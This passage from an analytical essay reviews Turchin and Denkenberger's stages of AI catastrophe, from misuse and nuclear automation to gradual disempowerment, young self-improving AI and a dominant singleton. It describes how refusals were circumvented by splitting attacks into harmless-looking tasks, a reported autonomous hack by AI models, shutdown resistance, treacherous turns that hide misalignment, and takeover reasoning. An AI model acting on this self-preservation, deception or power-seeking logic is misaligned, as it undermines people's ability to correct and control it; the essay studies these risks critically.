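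These refusals are unreliable. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could have dangerous uses. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots for purposes that included designing explosive devices. The spies in Anthropic's 2025 case got around Claude's training by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and by claiming to work for a security company testing its clients' defenses. People who have downloaded a model can also retrain it to stop refusing.

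Refusal training works against misuse only because it makes the model serve people other than its user. An AI that perfectly served its user would help a terrorist, so alignment can help prevent misuse only if it is with the interests of people in general. Developers also vet people who want access to advanced capabilities and monitor accounts for suspicious behavior. These measures would make sense even if the AI had no goals.

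It is now also harder to argue that these systems depend on people. The Irish Times reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models autonomously hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whatever stage these models belong to, they weren't superintelligent, and no malicious user was directing them. Training that reliably kept them within the limits OpenAI had set would have prevented the attack.

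### Nuclear command and strategic advantage

Nuclear weapons are already among the most automated weapons. A country may have only minutes to launch before enemy missiles arrive, so it makes almost all the decisions in advance, and a warning sets off a planned response. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that computer mistakes have been one of the main causes of past near misses, and that people prevented war by intervening quickly. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false. An AI in his place might have treated the warning as real. An AI that plans strategy might also choose a dangerous way to "win", such as striking first or building a doomsday weapon.

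These near misses involved ordinary computers, so they don't show that AI would make more mistakes. Even if it made fewer, the risk could go up if people trusted it too much. Suppose an old system gives ten false alarms in a certain period, and officers miss 1% of them. A new system gives only one in the same period, but officers rely on it so much that they would miss half of its false alarms. The expected number of mistaken launches rises from 0.1 to 0.5. There is no known case of this happening with AI, and the outcome depends heavily on how much time and authority people keep.

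A state might also use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Turchin and Denkenberger take this possibility from Kaj Sotala, Paul Christiano and others, who suggested that an AI might be able to take over the world with little or no self-improvement. Narrow AI might speed up research on other weapons. It might also help a nuclear superpower's secret service use the country's armed forces, money and information better, either by treating world politics as a board game or by analyzing data about whole societies. Turchin and Denkenberger think the lead would be smaller than a superintelligence's, so the superpower might still have to fight a war.

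The comparison with board games is not very persuasive. A program can play millions of chess games under fixed rules and learn from every defeat, but nobody can replay a war to see what would have worked. A superpower trying to take over the world would also need a way to disable the nuclear missiles hidden in its rival's submarines, because a better strategy alone wouldn't protect it from retaliation.

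If one superpower believed, even wrongly, that its rival was about to gain a decisive lead, it might start a war while it still could. Doubts about whether the lead is real are therefore only partly reassuring.

If the takeover succeeded, the result might be a permanent dictatorship with surveillance everywhere. Such a dictatorship wouldn't by itself meet Turchin and Denkenberger's definition of a global catastrophe, but they argue that it could lead to one because extremely complex societies are fragile and often collapse. This chain of events is still little more than speculation, as it was in 2018.

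### People displaced by an automated economy

The slowest route to catastrophe involves no attack or accident. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an economy in which machines produce goods for other machines and people gradually lose their place. They add that people who feel useless might turn to addictive AI-made entertainment, live shorter lives and have fewer children. They also say that welfare states and antitrust laws keep capitalism from pushing people out like this.

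Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* why those protections might fail. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers produce most goods and buy most of them with their wages. In the United States, pay for labor has stayed at around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. If AI can do nearly all the work, companies no longer need workers, and most people lose their main source of income. A government funded by taxes on AI companies also has less reason to care what its citizens want.

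Competition drives the process. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to one that lets AI make them faster and more cheaply, even if the owners of both would prefer to employ people. Companies that profit from automation can then use their money to sway public opinion and weaken laws that might have protected workers. On this account, antimonopoly laws and the welfare state may not last, since both depend on people having political power.

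People could lose influence without becoming poor. If the economy grew tenfold while labor's share of it fell from 60% to 6%, workers would still earn the same total as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence *relative disempowerment*. In the worse case, *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford to live. Only absolute disempowerment could lead fairly directly to extinction. Relative disempowerment is a loss of humanity's potential, so it falls outside the scheme.

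Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs can strike, vote, protest or refuse to use the technology, and past societies have often changed how they used new inventions. He thinks it implausible that a society would slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and argue that companies with growing economic power would weaken the resistance. They don't measure which side would be stronger. Workers have the most power to resist early on, while the economy still needs them, so the outcome depends a lot on whether they see the danger before they lose that power. Jedlička's objection makes a quiet decline less likely, but he still expects the conflict over AI to cause serious disruption, possibly before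 the most advanced systems exist.

If everybody had an AI assistant that faithfully served them, people could cooperate more easily to protect themselves, but they would still have a reason to compete. The assistants could warn people that they were losing power and help them organize. However, a business owner's equally faithful assistant might correctly advise replacing the staff, because a competitor would otherwise do so first.

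This route requires AI that can replace people at almost everything, so it fits better under human-level AI that doesn't improve itself than under narrow AI.

### The cost of not having advanced AI

Stopping at this stage, like banning AI, would leave other dangerous technologies in place. Turchin and Denkenberger see superintelligence as humanity's best chance of controlling advanced biotechnology and nanotechnology. They envision a global control system similar to Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny" and warn that delaying it for decades out of fear would leave humanity exposed.

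Whether delaying superintelligence is worthwhile depends on how dangerous other technologies are in the meantime and how much safer people could make AI with the extra time. Suppose other technologies have a 0.1% chance of ending civilization each year, and that a safe superintelligence would remove this risk. A 30-year delay then carries about a 3% chance of catastrophe from those technologies. If building superintelligence today had a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, the delay would be worthwhile if it brought that chance below about 17.6%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the existence of other dangers isn't enough to make delay a mistake.

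The argument is also weaker if using narrow AI to prevent other risks is dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves warn that a world government that used it this way, an idea they compare to the AI Nanny, could easily become an oppressive dictatorship.

Less advanced AI might also provide some of the protection. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to develop medicines and vaccines faster and to prevent misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. If work of this kind makes pandemics much less likely, we would lose less by waiting for superintelligence. But if AI that can design vaccines helps attackers more than defenders, stopping at this level could be worse than either returning to less capable AI or continuing to more capable AI.

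## Young AI: catastrophes while a self-improving system is still vulnerable

A self-improving AI that people can still switch off could expect to become far more powerful, but only if it survived the next few weeks or months. Turchin and Denkenberger think this makes a young AI dangerous in its own way, because it might do things in a hurry that a superintelligence would have no need to do.

### The argument from time pressure

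The argument starts from the premise that a young AI could achieve more of its goal by waiting. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips could start now with a few machines, or it could first become more capable and later turn whole planets into paperclips. If a paperclip made next year counts as much as one made today, the AI should put off nearly all production. An AI whose goal is to cure diseases should likewise put off most of its cures.

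A young AI may not get the chance to carry out its plans, because its owners might switch it off or a rival AI might overtake and stop it. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that dealing with these threats would therefore take up most of a young AI's effort, whatever its final goal. They build on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that AIs with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, because these help achieve almost any final goal. Bostrom lists five such *convergent instrumental goals*: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. So a paperclip maximizer and a benevolent AI would at first behave in almost the same way. The benevolent one might choose a less harmful way of gaining power, but only if this didn't endanger its eventual success.

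Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, add arming to the list. They define militarization broadly, as getting the means to kill opponents or to change their will without negotiating. The AI's opponents would be its owners, nation-states, teams working on other AIs, and any existing AIs. Stopping the other teams might be more urgent than disarming states, because a second AI could be much harder to defeat than a government.

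Turchin and Denkenberger expect a young AI to prefer simple and brutal methods, such as provoking a nuclear war, because these take less computation to plan. A superintelligence might take over without killing anyone, for example by using tiny machines to disable every weapon. A young AI couldn't build such machines, and it wouldn't have time to look for an elegant plan. It might kill people so that nobody could switch it off or build a rival. If it understood people poorly, it might also kill them to make the world easier to predict. On this account, the most dangerous period might be when an AI can cause a catastrophe and still needs one to take over.

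A serious problem with this step is that a young AI would depend on people. A nuclear war that stopped rival teams would probably also destroy the power stations and chip factories that the AI needed. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that the plan works only if the AI has its own energy source and a safe location. But an AI with its own power, factories and robots would already be close to maturity. The AI would therefore have to either act during a fairly short period when it no longer needed people but they still threatened it, or misjudge how much it needed them. Such a misjudgment is quite possible for a new system acting in a hurry.

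An AI might also take terrible risks because of how it makes decisions. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a benevolent AI that threatens to wipe out humanity unless it gets power, even though it expects a 99% chance of having to carry out the threat. If it considers victory more than 99 times as good as extinction is bad, the threat is worthwhile by its own calculation. Most people would deny that such an AI is benevolent. The example is an objection to building an AI that maximizes expected value without any limits on what it may do.

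An AI that is still on its makers' computers would have fewer ways to do harm. Turchin and Denkenberger think the main danger then is what it tells people. In an example they mention by the science fiction writer Stanisław Lem, people ask a machine to stop population growth. It recommends a certain toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each product activates a gene, and the two genes are dangerous only in combination, so somebody who checked each recommendation separately would approve both. The machine is just looking for the best solution to the problem and is not trying to hurt anybody.

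### Whether convergent goals are strong enough

Something can be useful for almost any goal and still not be worth the drawbacks of getting it. Money helps with most human projects, for example, but few people rob banks to get it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that we need substantial additional assumptions to conclude from the usefulness of self-preservation that AIs will resist shutdown with catastrophic results.

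In their chapter on military AI, Turchin and Denkenberger also assume that the AI's goals have no limits in space or time, or at least cover the whole Earth. Many tasks don't require such broad goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) points out that a system designed to do a limited task in a limited time needn't have any use for self-preservation or extra resources, however intelligent it is. For example, if a system has an hour to translate a document, surviving until next week doesn't help it do the task.

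Turchin and Denkenberger reply that an AI with such modest goals would probably have little effect on world events. If several AIs were competing for power, the ones that didn't seek it would lose. Even an AI that didn't normally maximize anything would have to pursue military goals until the contest was over, much as civilians put on uniforms in wartime. If there is such a contest, this is a good reason to expect the winner to be ruthless, but it doesn't show that there will be one.

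Experiments with current AI haven't settled whether AI systems have a goal of staying in existence. In 2025 researchers reported that AI agents had resisted shutdown. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes a criticism by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who suggested that the agents might have been responding to conflicting instructions. If people tell an agent to finish a task and also to allow a shutdown before the task is finished, it has to disobey one of the instructions, so its choice provides little evidence of such a goal.

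### Whether a badly aligned AI would give itself away

People would have a better chance of stopping a young AI if its bad goals showed before it learned to hide them. Turchin discussed this hope in 2015, crediting it to Ben Goertzel, but doubted it because many bad goals look harmless on a small scale. In a 2016 passage quoted in LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn*, Goertzel gave another reason for hope, arguing that an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon becomes complicated. People sometimes call his scenario the *sordid stumble*, in which a badly aligned AI misbehaves while it is still weak and clumsy, so its makers notice.

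But a treacherous AI might not need to lie much. It could do honest, useful work for years and conceal only what it would do if nobody could stop it. Goertzel's argument is stronger for the period before the AI understands its situation well enough to realize that it should hide anything. If an AI's abilities grow gradually, this period might last long enough for it to make some clumsy mistakes.

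Turchin later described how that period might end. *The Sharp Right Turn*, posted under his username (avturchin, 2023), predicts that all AIs will suddenly become very nice once they understand that looking misaligned leads to punishment. A takeover would happen only when one of them was ready. If he is right, the early mistakes are the most useful evidence people will get, and developers could waste it by training the AI until the mistakes disappear. Their absence would show only that the AI had learned what its developers punish.

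### The advantage of working with owners

An AI might do better by never trying to escape. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that escape and self-improvement conflict. An escaping AI has to be small and agile and pay attention to the outside world. Self-improvement takes a long time, requires a larger program and directs the AI's attention to its own workings. An AI that rebelled would have to do both while people were hunting for it. An AI that worked with its owners would have their protection and resources, and they could help if an attempted improvement went wrong.

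They think the owners would most likely be military, because armed forces would want the AI to gain power in the outside world. A company that wanted its AI to solve exotic mathematical problems would give it less help in gaining that power. There may also be a selection effect among the people in charge. If most of them refuse to start self-improvement because it is too dangerous, the person who does start it will probably be unusually ambitious and willing to take risks. An AI perfectly aligned with that person could still be very dangerous to everyone else.

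This advantage weakens the argument from time pressure. An AI with a government's full support is in no immediate danger of being switched off, so it can be patient. A desperate AI on the run would more likely be a weaker one, with less chance of taking over the world. But the government-backed AI would still have rivals, which would give both it and its owners a reason to hurry.

### How close the rivals would be

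In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger guessed that about 100 teams were trying to build artificial general intelligence and that all of them would succeed within two years of one another. If 100 successes are spread evenly over 730 days, they are about seven days apart. This is the mean gap, though they call it the median. If the dates are random, half the gaps are shorter than about five days.

Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that a seven-day lead would be enough for the first AI to gain a decisive advantage, because it has to test new versions of itself. Several AIs would then go through takeoff at once. In their chapter on military AI, they estimate an even shorter lead of about eight hours, assuming 1,000 teams and a single year, but acknowledge that most of those teams were working on narrow AI.

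The estimate depends heavily on the number of teams. If *n* teams succeed at random dates over a period of *T* days, the expected gap between the first and the second is *T*/(*n* + 1):

| Teams | Period | Expected lead of the first team | Chance of a lead longer than 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Two years | 122 days | 81% |
| 10 | Two years | 66 days | 66% |
| 100 | Two years | 7 days | 1.5% |
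| 1,000 | One year | 9 hours | Practically none |

Turchin and Denkenberger counted only around ten main players. Training the most capable models has become so expensive that few others can compete, so the first two rows are more realistic than the last two.

The dates needn't be evenly spread either. Suppose the successes of 100 teams still span about two years, but most fall near the middle, as in a bell curve. The first two would then be about 50 days apart, because very early successes are rare. On the other hand, one team's launch might provoke another to launch an AI that isn't ready.

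As examples of close races, Turchin and Denkenberger mention Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who filed for telephone patents within hours of each other, and the Soviet and American attempts to bring back the first samples from the Moon. But they picked these examples because the races were close, so the examples don't show that races usually are. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, even with the help of spies.

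Recent data suggests that leads among AI models now last weeks or months. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single index of ability. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed at the top for about seven weeks.

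Seven weeks is seven times Turchin and Denkenberger's estimate, but less than half of the 122 days for five teams. The comparison is rough because a company's lead lasts longer than its model's if the company's own new model overtakes the old one. The index also dates models by their release, though a company may have been using one privately for some time.

The value of a seven-week lead depends on how fast the leader improves. If its abilities double every seven weeks, it will be twice as capable as its rival when the rival starts. If they double every week, it will be 128 times as capable. Bostrom expects the leader to pull further ahead because improvement will get easier. Yampolskiy argues that intelligence may instead grow logarithmically, in which case the gap would shrink. If an AI's ability grew with the logarithm of the number of days since its takeoff began, then after a year the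 leader would be less than 3% ahead of a rival that started seven weeks later.

### War between AIs

According to Turchin and Denkenberger, warring AIs might attack each other's computers, try to ruin each other economically or use physical weapons. A physical war would be the most dangerous for people, because the AIs' hardware would be where people live. Each AI would probably also be hidden and spread over many computers, so its enemies couldn't attack it precisely. Even neutral countries might suffer, as they would from the nuclear winter after a war between superpowers.

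In a soft takeoff, AIs might merge with existing states. A government could gradually automate its army and administration until an AI ran most of the country. These AI states might keep today's borders and quarrels. Turchin and Denkenberger suspect that many powers would tend to form two blocs, as in the Cold War. Such a standoff might last a long time or break down very fast. In 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes in a "flash crash", which some researchers partly blame on high-speed computer trading. Two military AIs might likewise go from a stable standoff to open attacks before any person could intervene.

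Good values wouldn't necessarily prevent a war between AIs. Suppose one AI cares only about humans and another cares about all living beings. People would probably be fine under either. But if the first AI let people keep farming animals, the second might regard it as evil. Similarly, an AI that protected people's freedom to choose might conflict with one that wanted to make everybody happy whether or not they agreed. Turchin and Denkenberger compare these conflicts to the wars between Christian countries during the Reformation.

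Even two AIs with the same goals might prepare for war if neither could prove what its goals were. If they trusted each other, they could merge, or one could turn itself off. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed that AIs could show each other their source code to prove they would cooperate, but an AI might show fake code.

A small doubt could be enough to make both AIs arm. Suppose an AI would lose 100 units of whatever it values if it were defeated, but could prevent the defeat by giving up 5 units to arm. Arming is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the other AI is hostile. So an AI that was 90% sure of its rival's good intentions should still arm. The rival would then see the weapons and become more suspicious.

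Their concern for people would also leave both open to blackmail. They might even build doomsday weapons. If each builds one that goes off unless its own maker rules the world, at least one must go off.

Some researchers think that advanced AIs would be good enough at negotiating to avoid war. War destroys things that both sides could use, so there is usually some agreement that both would prefer. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, whom Turchin and Denkenberger quote, add that AIs would trade and cooperate only as long as this gained them more than force would. An AI with a large lead might therefore prefer force, while two evenly matched AIs would have more reason to make a deal. A close race makes several powerful AIs more likely, but it may also give them more reason to keep the peace.

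### Whether an AI would improve itself

The time-pressure argument assumes that a capable AI would improve itself if it could. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks self-improvement is much less likely than people generally assume. An AI that builds a more capable AI takes the same risk as people do when they build one, since the new AI might have different goals and be too powerful to stop. In Salib's example, a paperclip-making AI builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts taking apart the computers that the paperclip AI runs on.

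The paperclip AI might try to avoid this by copying its own goal into the new AI. But if the goal is to maximize "the paperclips that I make", each AI will count only its own paperclips, and they will compete for materials. The first AI's real goal might also differ from the one its programmers wrote down. This problem, known as *goal misgeneralization*, occurs when an AI learns a goal during training that usually goes along with the intended one but isn't the same. Evolution, for example, favored humans who had many descendants, but people came to want food and sex. An AI trained to make paperclips might likewise come to value steel for its own sake, while its successor might discover that aluminum works better.

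Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognizing the danger in doing so, and making a successor share their goals. He expects them to recognize the danger first, because most people can understand it but few can do advanced AI research. He thinks making a successor share their goals is the hardest. AIs would therefore refuse to improve themselves until they had solved that problem, and progress might level off at around human ability unless people pushed it further. He also thinks AIs could avoid an arms race with one another, partly by sharing their code. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI could cheat this method, and Salib concedes that it works only if the other AI can understand the relevant code.

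Turchin and Denkenberger noticed a similar problem. A self-improving AI can change its program while running, which might crash it, or it can change a copy. It then has to test the copy and switch it off if it fails, but the copy may be clever enough to resist. Unlike Salib, they expect the AI to keep improving while it looks for ways to control its successors. They suggest that it might treat people well in the hope that its successors would treat it well.

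Salib's argument is much stronger for an AI that is secure than for one under time pressure. Suppose an improved version of an AI has a 60% chance of keeping the AI's goals and, if it keeps them, a 90% chance of achieving them. Improving itself then gives the AI a 54% chance of success. If its chance without improvement is 70%, it should wait. If its owners are about to replace it and its chance without improvement is only 20%, it should take the risk. Threatening a young AI could therefore make it more willing to risk improving itself.

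Commenters on Salib's post suggested that an AI could improve itself in safer ways, such as by using faster processors, building narrow tools, or making temporary copies of itself and deleting them after each task. Salib replied that such changes are less likely to transform an AI's abilities. He also thinks self-modification is no safer for an AI than building a successor, because if the AI's goals changed, it would no longer want to change them back.

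Small improvements might still make an AI much more powerful. Turchin's rough estimate assumes that every method of improvement soon runs into diminishing returns. Suppose there are about 30 methods, such as better hardware and better learning, and each can only double an AI's power. If the gains multiply, the AI becomes 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as powerful as it was at the start. But this result depends almost entirely on the gains multiplying. If each method instead added an amount equal to the AI's original power, the AI would become only 31 times as powerful.

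Testing could also make self-improvement slow, because a more complex program has more ways to fail. Even finding out whether a new version is better can take a long time. If a new chess program wins 50.5% of its games against the old one, ignoring draws, it needs about 40,000 games to get two standard deviations ahead of chance. A computer can play that many games, but an AI can't compare versions of itself by repeatedly trying to take over the world. An AI in a hurry might skip tests, at the risk of crashing or losing its goals. If it did all the tests, its rivals would have more time to catch up. These difficulties make it less likely that one AI will take over unopposed and more likely that several will compete.

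If Drexler is right about automated research, AI progress may not depend on self-improving agents. He thinks such agents would be harder to build than separate systems that do research tasks under human guidance, and would offer little that these systems couldn't. If somebody later built a dangerous self-improving agent, it would face a world that already had very capable AI defenses.

Drexler's world would have no young AI, because no system in it would have both a plan to become more powerful and a reason to fear its owners. However, Drexler expects people to want AI systems that plan and act in the world, and he warns that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build. Time pressure would also remain, and a company with automated research and a rival seven weeks behind might skip safety tests, just as a young AI might. But its managers would have no reason to cause a global catastrophe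 on purpose, since they would die in it too. A catastrophe at this stage would therefore be more likely to come from an accident or misuse than from an AI trying to survive.

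## Mature AI: catastrophes from a system that already dominates

Once an AI has taken over the world, nobody can switch it off and no rival can overtake it. It no longer has to hurry, so it can turn from gaining power to pursuing its final goal. What happens to people then depends mainly on that goal.

Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily give a dominant AI system a better goal. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A system might understand people perfectly and still have making paperclips as its only goal.

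The AI would still have some reason to protect itself, because people who have built one superintelligence might build another. But a singleton could deal with this threat by watching people, whereas a young AI in a hurry might think it had to kill them.

### Paperclips and smiles

The best-known examples of a mature AI with a bad goal are the paperclip maximizer, from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and Yudkowsky's smile maximizer, which counts smiles to measure happiness.

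Turchin and Denkenberger class the paperclip maximizer as non-aligned and the smile maximizer as wrongly aligned. In either case people would probably die, as the AI used everything it could reach to make paperclips or printed smiles. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* also mentions an AI that reshapes every human face into a smile. The distinction between the two classes matters for prevention because the makers of the paperclip maximizer needed to consider human values at all, while the makers of the smile maximizer needed a better way to describe them.

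Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist whose proposal Yudkowsky was criticizing, thought the smile example was unfair. According to *Magical Categories*, he objected that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than we do, so tiny pictures of smiley faces wouldn't fool it. Yudkowsky replied that telling two pictures apart is trivial, since their pixels differ. The hard part is deciding which new pictures count as smiles, which the AI has to work out from its training examples.

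A mature AI would know a printed smile from a happy person, as Hibbard rightly says, but it could still count both toward its goal. If all its training examples showed real people, those examples would fit "a happy person" and "a mouth of this shape" equally well. Its makers could add pictures of printed smiles and mark them as wrong, but they would have to do the same for every other substitute a superintelligence might think of.

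A weak AI would do much the same thing whether it interpreted its goal as happy people or as smiles, because the easiest way for it to get smiles is to please people. A mature AI could make smiles without people. Suppose it takes ten tons of material to keep one smiling person alive, but only a milligram to print a smile. With ten tons, the AI could support one smiling person or print ten billion smiles.

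If a paperclip maximizer, a smile maximizer and a benevolent AI would all behave almost identically when young, makers watching a young AI can't learn much about which one they have built. Suppose they think all three are equally likely, and each would pass a safety test 95% of the time. After the AI passes, they should still think all three are equally likely. This argument assumes that the AI plans ahead. A smile maximizer too simple to plan ahead might start printing smiley faces immediately, and its makers could correct it.

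### Indifference and the use of the Earth

An AI could cause human extinction without paying much attention to people. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a singleton that ignores humanity. It might build a Dyson sphere, a structure around the Sun that collects solar energy, and leave the Earth in shadow. Its starships might also expose the Earth to radioactive exhaust. If people attacked the sphere, the AI would probably sterilize the planet. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people at all, people tend to die as a side effect.

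An AI might also have a use for the materials in people's bodies or in the Earth. Organic matter burns, so tiny self-replicating machines could use the whole biosphere as fuel. The planet itself is a much larger resource. Water, life and volcanoes have concentrated many rare elements into deposits that asteroids mostly lack, so large projects in space might require the AI to take the Earth apart.

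Turchin and Denkenberger nevertheless think an AI is less likely to kill people directly for their atoms than researchers once supposed, because it could have many reasons to keep them alive. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) gives such reasons, addressed to the AI itself. Killing everybody is irreversible, so an AI that might later find a use for people should wait. People might help it simulate human history, from which it could learn what kinds of alien AI to expect. It might also trade people, or information about them, to an alien AI.

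Turchin adds that sparing people would take very little of the AI's resources. He allows ten tons of material for each person to live in space, or about 100 billion tons for all of humanity. The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²¹ tons, which Turchin estimates is half of the solid material easily available in the inner solar system. The AI would therefore need less than one part in 100 billion of that material to shelter everybody.

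This is what the AI would give up to keep people in a shelter. Human bodies weigh only about half a billion tons in total, so their atoms would be worth even less to it. It would give up far more by leaving people on Earth, because sparing the planet would mean forgoing half of the solid material nearby. The AI might therefore take the Earth apart even if it had no interest in human atoms.

An AI also wouldn't need many people for the purposes Turchin describes. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a reply to a similar plea, accepts some of the arguments for keeping people but points out that they don't require keeping nearly as many as are alive now. Turchin says a small group would need a base of only several thousand tons. At ten tons per person, that base would hold several hundred people. If an AI kept only that many, humanity wouldn't be extinct, but civilization would have ended, which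 meets Turchin and Denkenberger's definition of a global catastrophe.

Sparing people looks like a much smaller sacrifice if the AI intends to spread through the universe, because it mainly delays the expansion. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. Even preserving the Earth would probably mean giving up less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Redwood puts the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at about 25%, with 15% coming from industrial expansion.

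These figures depend heavily on a guess about the AI's motives. Redwood Research estimates an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small reason to spare people, either because it cared about them a little or because someone else, such as aliens, would reward it. It also estimates an 80% chance that such a small reason would be enough, which gives about a 70% chance that people survive the expansion for this reason. One commenter on the post puts the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, which would reduce the 70% to about 10%.

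Yudkowsky and Soares are also much more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the AI would most likely wipe out humanity by consuming the Earth for resources. Redwood Research agrees that an all-powerful AI would kill people if it had no reason to spare them, but disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how likely the AI is to have such a reason.

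An AI's motives for killing people might also change as it grew stronger. A participant in the discussion *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks a weak AI is more likely than a strong one to kill most people to win a conflict. Turchin thinks human atoms would be worth more to a young AI, because bodies are a convenient source of fuel and building material. This partly supports the table's placement of human atoms under hidden AI. But Turchin also estimates that being switched off would be a billion times worse for a young AI than going without those atoms, so self-protection would be a much stronger motive at that stage.

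### An AI that its makers meant to be benevolent

A hacker might deliberately build an AI to kill or torture people, and nobody could stop it once it ruled the world. Turchin and Denkenberger list many more ways an AI could do terrible harm even though its makers wanted it to do good.

A mature AI might obey a command literally. If people told it to end human disease, it could kill everybody so that no one was left to get sick. Turchin and Denkenberger think almost any short set of commands has this problem, which is one reason legal systems are so large. Today's chatbots usually work out what people mean by such a request, so a superintelligence is very unlikely to misunderstand it. The remaining danger is that its goal is to satisfy the wording rather than the intention.

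An AI might also base its decisions on extremely unlikely outcomes with enormous stakes. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets a man's wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward. Suppose an AI thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that people will someday suffer something 10³⁰ times as bad as a death. The expected harm equals 10¹⁵ deaths, so the AI might kill all eight billion people now to prevent that suffering.

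An AI's makers could limit how bad it considers any outcome. If it can't count anything as more than a million times as bad as human extinction, a one in 10¹⁵ chance of avoiding the worst outcome can't justify killing everybody. However, such a limit would also weaken Turchin's message to future AIs, which relies largely on small chances of large benefits. For example, he argues that the AI might be in a simulation whose owners are testing how it treats people. Turchin replies that some of these chances aren't small, and he thinks the chance of being in a simulation is probably above 50%.

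A new belief could make an ordinary goal dangerous. If an AI that wants people to be happy starts to believe in an afterlife, it might kill them to send them to paradise. An AI might also have the wrong definition of "human". If the definition covers only white men, the AI has no reason to protect anybody else. If it covers aliens or people who haven't been born, the AI might kill living people because it decides they threaten future civilizations.

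One proposed solution is for the AI to work out what people would want if they had more time and intelligence, which Yudkowsky calls *coherent extrapolated volition*. Turchin and Denkenberger worry that the AI might settle on the values people share most widely, which could be those of tribal societies or even animals, including pleasure in fighting and killing. If it moved away from these shared values, it might find no single answer or adopt the values of one group, such as Chinese communists.

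They also suggest that an AI that took its values from the most popular television series might build a world like *Game of Thrones*. This is a weak objection to extrapolated volition, because people who enjoy watching a massacre don't want to be in one, and even a slight extrapolation of their wishes would show that. Such an AI would be using a crude substitute for what people want, as the smile maximizer does.

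Subtler errors might leave people alive in a world few of them would choose. An AI could keep people in jail-like conditions to prevent injuries, or make everybody calmer and more alike at the cost of love and creativity. It could also replace people with computer copies that have no consciousness. This replacement would clearly be a global catastrophe, because nobody would be left to experience anything. But people who are confined or pacified are not extinct and might still have a civilization. Many of these errors therefore seem to belong with the losses of potential that Turchin and Denkenberger meant to leave out.

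### When people could still prevent the harm

A mature AI may do harm because of a mistake its makers made years earlier, and training can hide such a mistake. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI seemed to have learned to get the coin, but when the researchers moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned the wrong goal, and nobody could see this in its behavior during training because both goals led to the same place.

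A smile maximizer could have the same problem. As long as it needs happy people to get smiles, its makers may have no reason to suspect that it has the wrong goal. By the time it can make smiles without people, it may be too powerful for them to correct.

This matters because Turchin and Denkenberger use an AI's stage to estimate how much time people have to prepare. Suppose an AI will take over in 20 years, but its makers will finish training its goals in 10 years and it will resist changes after that. People have 10 years to prevent a smile catastrophe, although the table puts the smile maximizer in the row for singletons. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss programmers' "sleeping" bugs only as technical faults and don't apply the idea to goals.

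Some of the errors could arise after training:

| Error | When it could arise | When it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| The AI counts smiles instead of happiness | During training | When the AI can make smiles without people |
| Tiny probabilities decide what the AI does | When its makers choose how it makes decisions | When it thinks of a possible outcome that is bad enough |
| The AI has the wrong definition of "human" | During training | When it has to decide whose interests count |
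| The AI starts to believe in an afterlife | After training, as it learns more | Soon after it adopts the belief |
| The AI takes a command literally | Whenever somebody gives the command, perhaps after the takeover | When it carries out the command |

It is much less clear how often an AI's goals would change after training. Redwood Research thinks an AI might develop odd preferences about people because people are so prominent in its training, but would probably prefer something less specific after thinking about it. An AI might also fail to pass its goals on to an improved version of itself. The coin experiment shows that some of a superintelligent system's errors could date from training, but nobody knows how many would, because nobody has observed a system become superintelligent.

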